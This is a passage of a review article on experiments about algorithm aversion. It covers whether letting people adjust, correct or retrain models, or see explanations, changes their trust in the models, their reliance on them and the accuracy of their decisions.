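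People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the method than people who could not. They were only slightly more confident that it had performed well, and that difference could be due to chance. Limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles made no detectable difference to either rating. If trust means expecting the system to help, confidence is closer to it than satisfaction is, so these results are better evidence that people enjoy adjusting a model than that adjusting it makes them trust it.

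For the second round, more than 80% of each group chose to use the model in some form, usually with adjustments. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% now chose to use it without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. People who had been able to adjust the model also rated it more highly relative to themselves.

This might mean that people come to respect a model when they can adjust it. But participants who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they didn't learn how inaccurate their forecasts would have been. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made those participants more inclined to rely on their own judgement.

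In the working paper, Dietvorst and colleagues also report that satisfaction and confidence fell significantly after feedback only among people who could not adjust the forecasts. They concluded that adjustability makes people more tolerant of errors. They moved these ratings to the supplement of the published article because participants gave the later ratings after reading about two alternative methods. Learning that other people could adjust the model might have been enough to make someone less satisfied. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people forgive a system's errors more easily when they can adjust it.

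In the first round, people who had to use the model unchanged had the smallest average error, and those who could adjust it freely did significantly worse. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who chose limited adjustment, 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who forecast alone. These people chose their own methods, so careful forecasters may have preferred certain ones. However, the researchers had randomly decided who was offered limited adjustment and who was offered free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

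### Replications with other tasks and other kinds of control

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the basic experiment with a different task. The study asked 280 people, recruited through Prolific, another website for paid research participants, to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average, and average demand was 190. When people could change each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% when they could change nothing. This gain of 23 points is close to the 24 points in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 2, but only 180 people made the choice, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 37 points.

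Half the participants also saw charts of how each input affected the model's predictions. Of those who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9% chose it if they had seen the charts and 60.2% if they had not. Across the whole sample, the average error was 108.8 bicycles with the charts and 115.9 without them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The margin of error on the 3.7-point difference in choices is about 14 points, and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed. Participants saw the charts before they knew they would have to choose, and some may not have studied them. The charts described the model in general and did not explain individual predictions.

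Average errors were 128.3 bicycles when people could change nothing, 109.5 with the 50-bicycle limit and 100.0 when everyone saw the predictions and could change them freely. Free adjustment did at least as well as limited adjustment here, which appears to conflict with Study 3. The results probably differ because about a quarter of the people with the 50-bicycle limit rejected the model and predicted without seeing its output, whereas everyone with free adjustment saw it. Much decision-support software shows its advice in every case and lets users depart from it, so free adjustment may be the closer comparison for a hospital or a shop.

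Bohlen and colleagues point out that 67 of the 68 participants who beat the model had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's shortcomings, but the count alone doesn't show that anyone found a fault. About 165 participants could both see and change the predictions, so only around 40% of them beat the model. If people made small changes at random, somewhat fewer than half would beat the model over 20 predictions by luck.

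In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated an experiment on outcome control and confirmed its benefits only in part. They also tested process control and found that people became more willing to use a model when they could choose the algorithm that trained it, but not when they could change its inputs. Combining outcome and process control did not reduce aversion more than either did alone.

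An organisation therefore cannot assume that giving people more control over a model will make them use it more. Letting people change the inputs, which can affect every prediction, did not make them more willing to use the model, but letting them move a forecast by 2 percentiles did in Study 2. A choice of inputs may still be worth offering if users know which inputs are unreliable, because it could make the predictions more accurate.

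### An experiment in which uptake rose and accuracy fell

Public institutions often recommend keeping a person in an automated decision process to catch its mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested whether this makes people more willing to use an algorithm and whether they correct it well. They asked 292 people in Zurich, most of them students, to forecast maths scores. Participants chose between recommendations from a statistical model and those from another person. The researchers chose recommendations that differed by at most 2 percentiles for any one score, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

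Participants who had to submit the recommendations unchanged chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although it was no more accurate than the human alternative. Those who could change the recommendations by any amount chose the algorithm 73% of the time. These participants had not seen the algorithm make errors, so their preference for it is compatible with the original findings on algorithm aversion.

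The participants' changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Yet people who could adjust the recommendations were more confident in the predictions they submitted, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41 for those who could not. An organisation that surveyed its staff after introducing such a control might therefore report an improvement even though decisions had become worse.

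The adjustments also failed to guard against serious mistakes. Sele and Chugunova separated out the least accurate quarter of the recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. People changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others, and their changes were smaller (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3). The participants had the same facts about each student as the model, so they probably could not tell which students would do much better or worse than their profiles suggested. A teacher who knew the students might have done better.

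Wrong advice can also affect the person who is supposed to check it, so someone who has seen the system's answer is not an entirely independent check. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes, with support from what they believed was an AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgements.

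### Why uptake and accuracy can move together or apart

The table compares the experiments in which people chose whether to use the model. The alternative to the model was another person's recommendation in Sele and Chugunova's experiment and the participant's own forecast in the others.

| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose it when they could | Accuracy when they could |
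|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 32% | 76% with a limit on each change; 73% with 10 free changes | Better |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers | 47% | 75% with a limit on each change; 77% with 10 free changes | Possibly better with the limit; no better with 10 free changes |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 47% | 68% to 71% | Better |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% | Better |
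| Sele and Chugunova | 66% | 73% | Slightly worse |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts leads some people to use it who would otherwise have rejected it, which helps if the model is better than their alternative. But it also lets every user change the forecasts, including people who would have accepted them unchanged, which hurts if the changes are bad.

Let M be the model's average error, A the average error of the alternative, and c the error that people add when they adjust the model. If their changes are helpful, c is negative. Let u₀ be the share of people who choose the model when they can't change it, and u₁ the share who choose it when they can. If people who accept the model and people who reject it are equally good forecasters, the average errors are

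without adjustment: u₀M + (1 − u₀)A

with adjustment: u₁(M + c) + (1 − u₁)A

Adjustment therefore reduces the average error if

c < (A − M) × (u₁ − u₀) ÷ u₁

Figures from two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues give a rough estimate of how adjustability affects average error. In Study 3, people who forecast alone had an average error of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. In Study 2, adjustability raised uptake from 47% to 71%. With these figures, adjustability lowers the overall average error as long as people's changes add less than 2.1 percentiles to the model's error. Those who chose limited adjustment in Study 3 had an error 0.3 percentiles below that of the unchanged model, while those who adjusted freely added about 2.1. Limited adjustment would therefore reduce the overall average from 21.5 to 19.8, but free adjustment would leave it at 21.5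 because people's changes would cancel the benefit of higher uptake.

The same inequality explains the other results. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative was as accurate as the model, so A − M was zero. More people chose the algorithm, but this could not improve the predictions, and the adjustments made them worse. In the first round of Study 3, everyone had to use the model, so adjustability could not increase uptake and could help only by improving the forecasts. Similarly, if a hospital already requires staff to follow a system's recommendations, allowing adjustments will improve accuracy only if the changes match the system's errors closely enough to correct them.

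If the users are better than the model, A − M is negative and high uptake would be a bad sign, because persuading more of them to use the model makes the decisions worse unless their adjustments more than make up for its weakness. Sele and Chugunova likewise expect the balance to depend on the system's reliability, the person's expertise, and whether the person can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.

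An operator can estimate most of these quantities from the same records it needs to judge its users' adjustments. It also needs some cases that people decided without the system, preferably chosen at random. If they are not chosen at random, they may be mainly difficult cases in which users rejected the system, which would make unaided decisions look worse than they are.

### Setting the sensitivity of an assistant

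Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, studied adjustments to a setting, whereas the adjustments described so far changed individual outputs. Their software detected and highlighted meeting requests in emails so that users could add the meetings to a calendar with a click. A slider let users choose between fewer detections, with more missed requests, and more detections, with more false alarms.

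The researchers recruited 150 people for an initial study and analysed the answers of those who passed an attention check. Participants who had the slider rated their feeling of control at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 for those without it, and 87% moved the slider from its starting position.

Another 400 people took part in a task-based study, and the researchers kept 325 of them after similar checks. Each person handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant, both of which were right about 10 and wrong about 10. The cautious version missed eight requests and raised two false alarms, while the sensitive version missed two requests and raised eight false alarms.

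People rated the sensitive version as more accurate, at 71% compared with 58%, and were more willing to use it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that a false highlight is easy to ignore, whereas a missed request makes the user read the email more closely and enter the meeting by hand. The participants also had to deal with every email themselves, so they were likely to notice a miss. Nurses, who rarely learn of an alert system's misses, might prefer the cautious version of a similar system. How users rate a threshold therefore depends partly on which errors they can see and which ones make work for them, and these may not be the errors that do the most harm.

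Among people who used the cautious version, acceptance fell by 0.8 points on the seven-point scale without preparation, but by only 0.2 points if they had first used the slider. Among people who used the sensitive version, the slider made no significant difference. The comparison for the cautious version involved 18 people with the slider and 23 without preparation. It was also one of six such comparisons, none of which the researchers had predicted individually, so the result could easily be a fluke.

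Even if the effect is real, better performance cannot explain it, because people who received some kind of preparation were no faster or more accurate at the task than people who received none. The slider was effectively a placebo, since the assistant ran during the task in whichever version the researchers had assigned at random. The experiment therefore can't show whether users would choose a good threshold if the slider worked.

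Users may choose settings poorly before they have worked with the system. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which people's stated preferences did not match their behaviour or performance. A user who sets a threshold on the first day has to guess how annoying the false alarms will be and how often a miss will matter. An organisation could ask users to choose again after a few weeks, when they have some experience of both.

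### What single sessions with paid participants cannot show

Most of these experiments took one sitting of less than an hour. In Study 3, the longest test of continued use, people made 10 more forecasts straight after learning their results. Feedback did not immediately drive them away, but this is weak evidence of how a buyer would react to seeing the same model's errors every week for a year. Bohlen and colleagues name the single session as a limitation of their study. The pleasure of having a new control may wear off, or users may become better at adjusting as they learn where the model fails.

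The participants had only the information the researchers gave them, whereas a buyer may know the neighbourhood and a doctor can examine the patient. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments can improve forecasts when people have important information that the model lacks, in which case a tight limit would be a mistake. They say research with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

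The stakes were also low, as participants in Study 2 could earn at most 50 cents for accuracy. A caseworker may have to explain to a manager why they departed from a recommendation, and may harm an applicant by following a bad one. Either risk could change how often people adjust the system's output. In most of the experiments, the main measure of success was whether people chose to use the system. Staff often don't have that choice, though they can choose how much attention to pay to the system.

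The people in the final samples were probably more attentive than ordinary users. Before Study 3, the researchers turned away 206 people who failed a reading check, and another 208 left before completing their forecasts. Kocielnik and colleagues excluded 19% of participants in their larger study. Such checks are reasonable in an experiment, but a hospital can't exclude staff who skip the instructions. Recruitment may also affect the results. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports studies run on both Mechanical Turk and Prolific and discusses how hard it is to replicate this kind of research with online participants.

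In the experiments where people adjusted forecasts, their changes also had no effect on the model. A participant who noticed that the model underestimated a certain kind of student had to make the same correction for every such student. The experiments therefore can't show how people respond when a system learns from their corrections, or when it fails to.

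## Experiments in which people correct or retrain the model

Correcting the model itself, instead of one output at a time, could permanently fix a recurring fault, but if the model doesn't improve, users have a new reason to be disappointed. In many experiments on such corrections, the model only appeared to learn. Researchers simulated the learning so that all participants would see the same outputs and any difference in trust would come from the act of correcting.

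### Ways to correct a model

People who correct a model by labelling cases may choose the cases themselves, or the software may pick the ones most likely to improve the model, a method called active learning. Active learning needs fewer labels, but a user who sees mainly difficult cases may conclude that the model is worse than it is.

Labelling an example gives a model the right answer, while changing the weights of its inputs can also convey the reasons for that answer. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, compared the two methods using a model that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Trained on only 16 emails, the model classified 76.5% of the test emails correctly. Adding one participant's labels for 20 more emails raised this to 83.6% on average. Other participants named three important words in each of the 20 emails. The researchers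 raised each word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant chose and lowered it by 20% for the other, which brought accuracy to 86.2%. These gains probably depended on the tiny training set, which 20 labels more than doubled. In a model trained on thousands of hospital records, 20 labels would change very little.

Editing an explanation can help when a model gets the right answer for a bad reason, such as filing an email under hockey because of the sender's name. Relabelling can't help there because the label is already correct. The developer can turn the user's edit into new training examples, such as copies of the email with different names and the same label.

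People can also clean the training data by removing irrelevant inputs, excluding impossible values or correcting an imbalance between groups. This is a form of process control. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* found that letting people influence an algorithm's inputs reduced aversion less than letting them influence its outputs.

### Correcting boxes around faces

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) expected correcting a system to work like having a say in a human team, with trust rising if the system improved afterwards and falling if it did not. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs in which software had supposedly drawn a box around every face. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and had deliberately made mistakes in 18 of the 90 photographs, either boxing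 other objects or leaving faces without a box. For some participants accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds, for others it fell from 90% to 70%, and for the rest it stayed at 80%.

About half the participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told them the system would learn from these corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated. The others only marked each photograph as right or wrong and believed their answers would go to the researchers.

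People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate. Both effects were modest, with correction accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Participants noticed whether the system was getting better or worse, but this made no detectable difference to their trust. Those who saw it improve were more convinced that it had used their feedback than those who saw no change. Even when the system improved, though, correcting it did not bring the expected gain in trust.

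Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting errors makes them easier to remember. Participants could approve a good photograph at once but had to spend time on a bad one. Correction may also have been a nuisance. The experiment can't separate either explanation from the effect of believing that the system was learning, because only the participants who made corrections believed this.

### A second experiment with the same photographs

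In 2026, Honeycutt and colleagues separated the effect of correcting a system from the effect of believing that it was learning. Experiment 1 had 107 participants, and the system's accuracy stayed at 80% throughout. Some participants corrected boxes, while others only marked photographs right or wrong. The researchers told some people in each group that the system would learn from their answers and told the others that it would not.

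Telling people that the system was learning made no significant difference to trust, estimated accuracy or perceived change. This was a fairly weak test, because the people told this only slightly agreed that the system used their feedback correctly (an average of 4.71 on a seven-point scale).

According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the new analysis does not support this. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust, and its effect on estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. That result only just reached significance, and the 2020 experiment found no such difference.

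If correcting boxes reduces trust by as much as it appeared to in 2020, a study of 107 people would have roughly a 65% chance of detecting it, so the new result does not refute the old one. The two experiments are also not independent, because two of the four groups in Experiment 1 consist of participants from 2020. Together they suggest that correcting obvious mistakes may slightly reduce trust, but this effect is not established.

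Participants in every group thought the system became less accurate between the first round and the third, although its accuracy never changed. Marking errors without correcting them was apparently enough to create this impression.

### Correcting a text classifier

Experiments 2 and 3 tested whether the harm disappears when feedback involves judgement. Participants read 45 textbook passages in three rounds of 15. Software classified each passage as history or computer science and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its answer. The researchers kept accuracy at 80% and gave the classifier obvious flaws. For example, they reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so they counted as evidence of history.

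In an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues, one group reviewed the results and believed their answers would go to researchers. A second group corrected the classifications and rated the highlighted words. A third did the same and also chose five words of their own. The experimenters told the second and third groups that the software would learn between rounds, but it did not.

The table gives the results. The p-value is the probability, if feedback had no effect, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

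| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 144 workers on Mechanical Turk | 94 computing students |
| Order of the passages | The same for everyone | Varied |
| Effect of feedback on trust | None detected (p = 0.43) | None detected (p = 0.23) |
| Effect on estimated accuracy | None detected (p = 0.39) | None detected (p = 0.42) |
| Effect on how relevant the words seemed | None detected (p = 0.62) | None detected (p = 0.43) |
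| Estimated accuracy over time | Rose in every round | Rose from the first round to the third |

Participants thought the classifier was improving whether or not they had given it feedback. Experiment 3 varied the order of the passages in case the later ones in Experiment 2 had happened to look easier. Participants still thought the classifier was improving, though the impression was weaker. Staff who are asked whether a system has improved might therefore say that it has, even if nobody has changed it.

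### Testing the explanation

Honeycutt and colleagues argue that the kind of feedback explains the difference. Whether a photograph contains a face in a given place is a matter of fact, so drawing a box corrects an error and makes people notice it. Choosing the five most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so it may feel like teaching the system to match the user's judgment. They point out that earlier studies with favourable results, including Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, also let people influence the system with their own judgment.

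Their experiments don't test this directly. They did not vary how subjective the feedback was within one task, and the text classifier explained its answers while the face detector did not. They also did not measure what participants remembered. The second group in Experiments 2 and 3 fits the explanation especially poorly. These participants corrected classifications that had a definite right answer, as the people drawing boxes did, but their trust did not detectably fall.

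Smith-Renner and colleagues provide a better test, because the sport discussed in an email is also a matter of fact. Participants labeled 91% of the emails correctly and 1% incorrectly, and were unsure about the rest. The researchers ran two experiments with 180 people each, one with the weak model and one with a model that was right 94.4% of the time. Each participant reviewed 20 emails. Some gave the model no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its answers, and others named three important words in each email. Half of all participants also saw the three words that most influenced the model. The researchers asked everyone for the right answer to each email, so even people who gave the model no feedback had to notice its mistakes.

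With the weak model, both kinds of feedback raised trust, although the explanation predicts that people who correct clear errors will lose trust. With the strong model, feedback had no consistent effect, but people who had to name words without seeing the model's own words trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. Memorable errors are unlikely to be the reason, because that model made only two mistakes in the 20 emails. Participants may have resented naming 60 words for a model that needed little correction, especially as they could not see which words it already used.

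The table compares people who gave more feedback with people who gave less.

| Experiment | What people corrected | Was there a clear right answer? | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues, 2020 | Boxes around faces | Yes | Lower |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Boxes around faces | Yes | None detected |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, Experiments 2 and 3 | Topics of passages | Yes | None detected |
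| Honeycutt and colleagues, Experiments 2 and 3 | Topics and relevant words | Partly | None detected |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Topics of emails | Yes | Higher |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Relevant words | Partly | Higher |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Relevant words, without an explanation | Partly | Lower |

Whether there was a clear right answer does not predict how trust changed. The results fit somewhat better with the idea that corrections make errors more noticeable. People who named words for the weak model rated it less accurate than people who gave no feedback did, just as those who redrew boxes in 2020 thought the face detector less accurate. But the people who named words also trusted the model more, so a lower opinion of a system's accuracy does not always mean less trust in it.

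The timing of the trust question may explain why similar tasks with highlighted words raised trust in one study and not in the other. Smith-Renner and colleagues told participants that the model would use their feedback once they had finished all 20 emails, then asked whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails. Of the people who had given the weak model feedback, 82% expected it to correctly sort an email it had previously got wrong, so they may have been expressing trust in the repaired model. The face detector and the textbook classifier had supposedly learned twice before the researchers asked about trust, but were still making mistakes.

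Timing doesn't explain all the results. In the 2020 study, people who corrected boxes trusted the system less even when they saw it improve, and in Experiment 1, whether participants believed the system was learning made no difference. A direct test would measure trust before and after an update, and vary whether the update worked. If timing is the reason, a company that surveys users soon after introducing a correction feature will measure their hopes for the feature.

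Many people expect a model to improve even without their feedback. Among participants who gave the weak model no feedback, 53% thought it would now correctly label an email it had got wrong. One explained that "these programs get better as they function". Such users may be disappointed by a system that never changes, even if its operator never promised changes.

Explanations reduced trust in the weak model, whose highlighted words often made little sense, and increased frustration. Being able to give feedback reduced frustration, so participants who saw explanations but could not respond had an especially bad experience. An organisation that shows users how a poor model works should expect complaints and have a way to act on them.

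### Healthcare workers retraining a diabetes model

In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) let people retrain a working model and see the result. Their 74 participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and others in healthcare, including trainees, and all had experience with diabetic patients. The model predicted type 2 diabetes from records of female patients, using measurements such as blood glucose, body mass index and age. The records contained many impossible zero values and far more patients without diabetes than with it.

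Half the participants edited the data by hand. They chose which inputs to keep and set upper and lower limits for each, excluding patients whose values fell outside them. The other half reviewed corrections proposed by software, with charts of the data before and after correction, and chose which to apply. Everyone had 10 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible and could retrain it repeatedly.

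Of the participants who edited by hand, 84% improved the model, compared with 67% of those who used the automated corrections. With 37 people in each group, this gap could be due to chance, but the difference in the models' accuracy scores was highly significant. On average, 71% of the manual group's attempts raised accuracy, compared with 51% of the automated group's. The manual group clicked more but did not retrain the model significantly more often.

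Trust rose slightly in both groups, but neither the rises nor the difference between them was significant. People who built more accurate models did not trust them significantly more. Editing by hand produced better models but no detectable change in trust. Since both groups had some control, the experiment can't show whether having control at all affects trust.

A dashboard showed participants a score for the estimated quality of the training data, next to descriptions of the data and the model's main risk factors. Several said that a higher score would make them trust the predictions more. One said of a lower score, "I'll be more sceptical and rely on my own judgment". The display could help people calibrate their trust if the score reflects how well the model will work for their patients. Participants also wanted to know where the data came from, which a quality score may not cover.

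Some people in the manual group worried about having too much control, and one said that "Incorrect changes can be too risky". Some became sceptical when their changes made the model worse. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend peer approval, a record of every change and a way to undo it. They also suggest combining manual and automated corrections, as their group had suggested in *EXMOS* (2024), which found that users differ in how much control they want.

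The gains in accuracy need checking before anyone relies on them. A nurse who sets an upper age limit of 60 may remove some confusing records, but the model learns nothing about older patients. People who retrain a model repeatedly and keep the highest-scoring version may choose one that suits only the test cases. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that direct control can introduce bias and overfitting, in which a model fits the data it was trained on well and new data poorly. A hospital could guard against both by testing the edited model on patients the editors have not seen and on those whose records they removed.

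### Watching a system improve

Users may care more about seeing a system improve than about having caused the improvement. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested whether seeing an algorithm learn restores reliance after people have seen it err. In the study, 452 people forecast the number of calls to a call centre, eight times for practice and a ninth time that affected their pay. In the ninth round, they made a forecast, saw an adviser's and could then revise their own. The researchers described the adviser as either prediction software or a human expert.

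Some participants did not see the adviser's forecasts until the ninth round, while others saw them, along with the true figures, throughout the eight practice rounds. For some of this second group, the adviser's error stayed between about 4% and 6%, and for others it fell from 12% to just under 5%. The improving adviser was slightly less accurate over the eight rounds as a whole, but the two versions had almost the same error in the last one.

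The table gives the average weight of advice, where 100% means adopting the advice fully.

| Experience with the adviser | Software | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| None before the ninth forecast | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| Saw it err without improving | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Saw it err and improve | 63.6% | 54.9% |

People relied on the software much less after seeing it err without improving, but seeing it improve restored about two-thirds of the lost reliance. Reliance on the human expert varied much less. These results fit seven studies by Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022), which found that people avoid algorithms that err, partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. This seems to conflict with the expectation of many email sorters that their model would correct itself. One possible explanation is that people expect "machine learning" to improve with use but don't expect this of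 an ordinary forecasting program.

More reliance was not necessarily better. If a person and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best forecast gives each a weight of 50%. People's own forecasts were off by 5.5% on average in a trial run, and the software's final error was about 4.5%, so the ideal weight on the software was around 60%. By this rough standard, people who saw the software err without improving relied on it too little, those who saw it improve were about right, and those who had never seen it work relied on it too much. Seeing the software err may have corrected some excessive trust as well as creating some distrust.

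Other studies also find that signs of improvement make people more accepting of algorithms. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with 905 people that the preference for humans over AI shrank when both were improving. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies with 1,167 participants, who used algorithms more when they were labeled "learning". A label is easier to provide than a record of past performance, but it gives users less to judge by.

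In Berger and colleagues' experiment, participants watched the adviser improve but did nothing to cause the improvement. The adviser also improved in every round, whereas a retrained model may get worse before it gets better. The experiment is good evidence that visible progress encourages reliance, but it provides little evidence about how users react when a model gets worse after they correct it.

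Explanations can help people see whether a model has learned the right thing. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, showed people short sessions in which a model received feedback. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the correct rule. The share was 65% when explanations showed the model settling on the correct rule, and 12% when they showed that it was not settling. In this small study, trust rose and fell with the evidence, as calibrated trust requires.

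### Noticing when a correction has made things worse

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied whether people can tell if their corrections have helped. Their 280 participants corrected a program that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each round, the software switched to whichever of several ready-made versions of the program best matched the corrections so far. When participants had to accept every update, about a third of the updates did not improve average performance across 18 grids.

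The researchers told all participants that an update could make the program worse. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. Participants in one group saw both versions on the grid they had just corrected, while those in another saw them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most.

When an update was harmful overall, people who saw the same grid again made the right choice 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Those who saw the contrasting grid were right 72.7% of the time. Replaying the same grid helped people judge whether the program had improved on that grid, but the program could improve there while getting worse overall. Solomon and colleagues also see a tendency to assume that feedback always helps.

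People nevertheless thought the replay better showed how their feedback had changed the program, so a company that chose between the two displays by asking users might pick the one that led to worse decisions. At the end, participants could earn a bonus by playing themselves or letting the program play for them. The group that saw contrasting grids was the only one in which people who let the program play had significantly better programs than those who played themselves, so that group's trust was better calibrated.

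The researchers used the game's known scoring rule to find the most revealing grid. Hospitals rarely have such a rule, but they could show clinicians the past cases with known outcomes on which the old and new models disagree most. A clinician who had complained about one missed complication would then see other changes besides the correction of that case. Clinicians would also need to know how many patients each model got right, since the largest disagreements may not be typical.

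## Experiments on visible evidence and on controls that do nothing

Users who cannot change a system may trust it more if they can see what data it learned from, how it reaches its results or how often it has been right. People often say that such evidence matters to them. Several of the healthcare workers who edited the diabetes model, for instance, said a higher data-quality score would make them trust its predictions more. But Bohlen and colleagues' charts of how a model worked did not significantly change how many people chose it. Other experiments have compared different kinds and amounts of evidence. In separate studies, researchers have given people a control that does nothing and asked whether they like the system better.

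### Six ways to present a model's advice

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people on Prolific, none with medical expertise in diabetes, which of two meals would better keep a diabetic person's blood sugar stable. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, again after seeing an AI model's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of extra support. Each kind of support was given to 18 participants. Participants rated their trust before and after the experiment, apparently on a seven-point scale.

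| Support for the third answer | Trust before | Trust after |
|---|---|---|
| A written explanation | 5.17 | 4.89 |
| Pictures with the foods labelled | 5.33 | 5.06 |
| The model's confidence, and an estimate of the user's | 5.22 | 5.00 |
| A request to enter one's own confidence and guess the model's | 4.61 | 4.28 |
| Questions that prompt the user to reflect | 5.67 | 5.28 |
| A chart of the model's and the user's past results | 5.06 | 4.28 |

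Average trust fell in every group, although the paper's abstract mentions improved trust. Only the fall from 5.06 to 4.28 was statistically significant. It occurred in the group with the chart according to the paper's tables, but in the group with the reflective questions according to its text, so it is unclear whether the chart or the questions reduced trust. The result could also be a fluke, because the paper makes 30 such before-and-after comparisons and one or two would probably be significant by chance.

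The first rating seems to have concerned AI systems in general, so some of the fall may only mean that participants thought less of this model than of AI as a whole. They had some reason to, since the model was wrong 22.5% of the time. One participant noticed that it kept mentioning pizza when there was none on the plate. People who started with high trust tended to lose some, while those who started with moderate trust tended to gain some. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be calibration, but extreme ratings usually move toward the average the second time people give them.

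The participants' answers are more informative than their ratings, because the answers show that participants followed the advice without being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones. When someone's first answer disagreed with the model's suggestion, they switched to the model's answer 42% of the time if the model was right and 46% if it was wrong. As a result, the suggestions raised participants' accuracy only from 64.6% to 67.5%, while the model alone scored 77.5%.

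Participants who saw confidence levels became significantly better at following correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones, and they answered more questions correctly, but their trust did not rise. A survey of trust alone would not have shown this benefit. Participants who had to enter confidence levels themselves showed no significant gain in accuracy, reliance or trust. One of them said they had already made up their mind by the third answer.

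The evidence on the other displays is weaker. The chart of past results produced a borderline gain in accuracy and no significant change in reliance. One kind of explanation also improved accuracy, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it was the written or the visual one. No participants gave a third answer without extra support, so part of any improvement may have come from looking at the meals again.

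### How much explanation is enough

In *The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking*, Pinzger (2025) tested whether the length of a written explanation matters. In two experiments published in the *Journal of Management Control*, participants played the head of a toy company who had to forecast demand for a new product. In the first, a product manager predicted 70,000 units and a data scientist's algorithm predicted 50,000. Participants made their own forecast and then reported how much weight they had given each source.

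Some of them had also read an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They learned, for example, that it classified social media posts and news articles as positive or negative, and that its developer had trained it on some data and tested it on other data. Among the 196 people who passed the attention checks, those who had read the explanation gave the algorithm a weight of 56.8%, compared with 55.7% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

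In the second experiment, 90 people made forecasts for four regions. Those who learned only that the data scientist had built an algorithm gave it a weight of 47.2%. The weight was 59.9% with a short explanation of how it worked, and 58.5% with a longer one with examples and repetition. The short explanation therefore raised reliance by about 13 percentage points, and the extra detail had no detectable effect.

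Pinzger suggests that too much information may overload people. The results show reliance levelling off but not falling, because the 1.4-point gap between the short and long explanations has a margin of error of about 10 points. When Pinzger calculated the weights from people's actual forecasts, the weight was slightly higher for the long explanation (59.1%) than for the short one (58.9%).

The experiments may have given different results because the least informed group in each was told a different amount. In the first, people without the explanation still read that the algorithm combined data from several sources. If a sentence like that provides most of the reassurance, a fuller explanation would add little. Pinzger instead suspects that the difference came from a word puzzle that participants in the first experiment did beforehand, which was meant to put them in an analytic or intuitive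 frame of mind.

Neither experiment can show whether participants were right to rely more on the algorithm. The product was fictional, so there were no real sales to check the forecasts against, and the explanations did not include the algorithm's past accuracy. A clear description of a poor algorithm might have increased their reliance just as much.

Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021), in *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, link transparency's effect on people's use of advice to the algorithm's complexity. People who learn how an algorithm works and think it too simple may stop using its advice, even if the advice is accurate.

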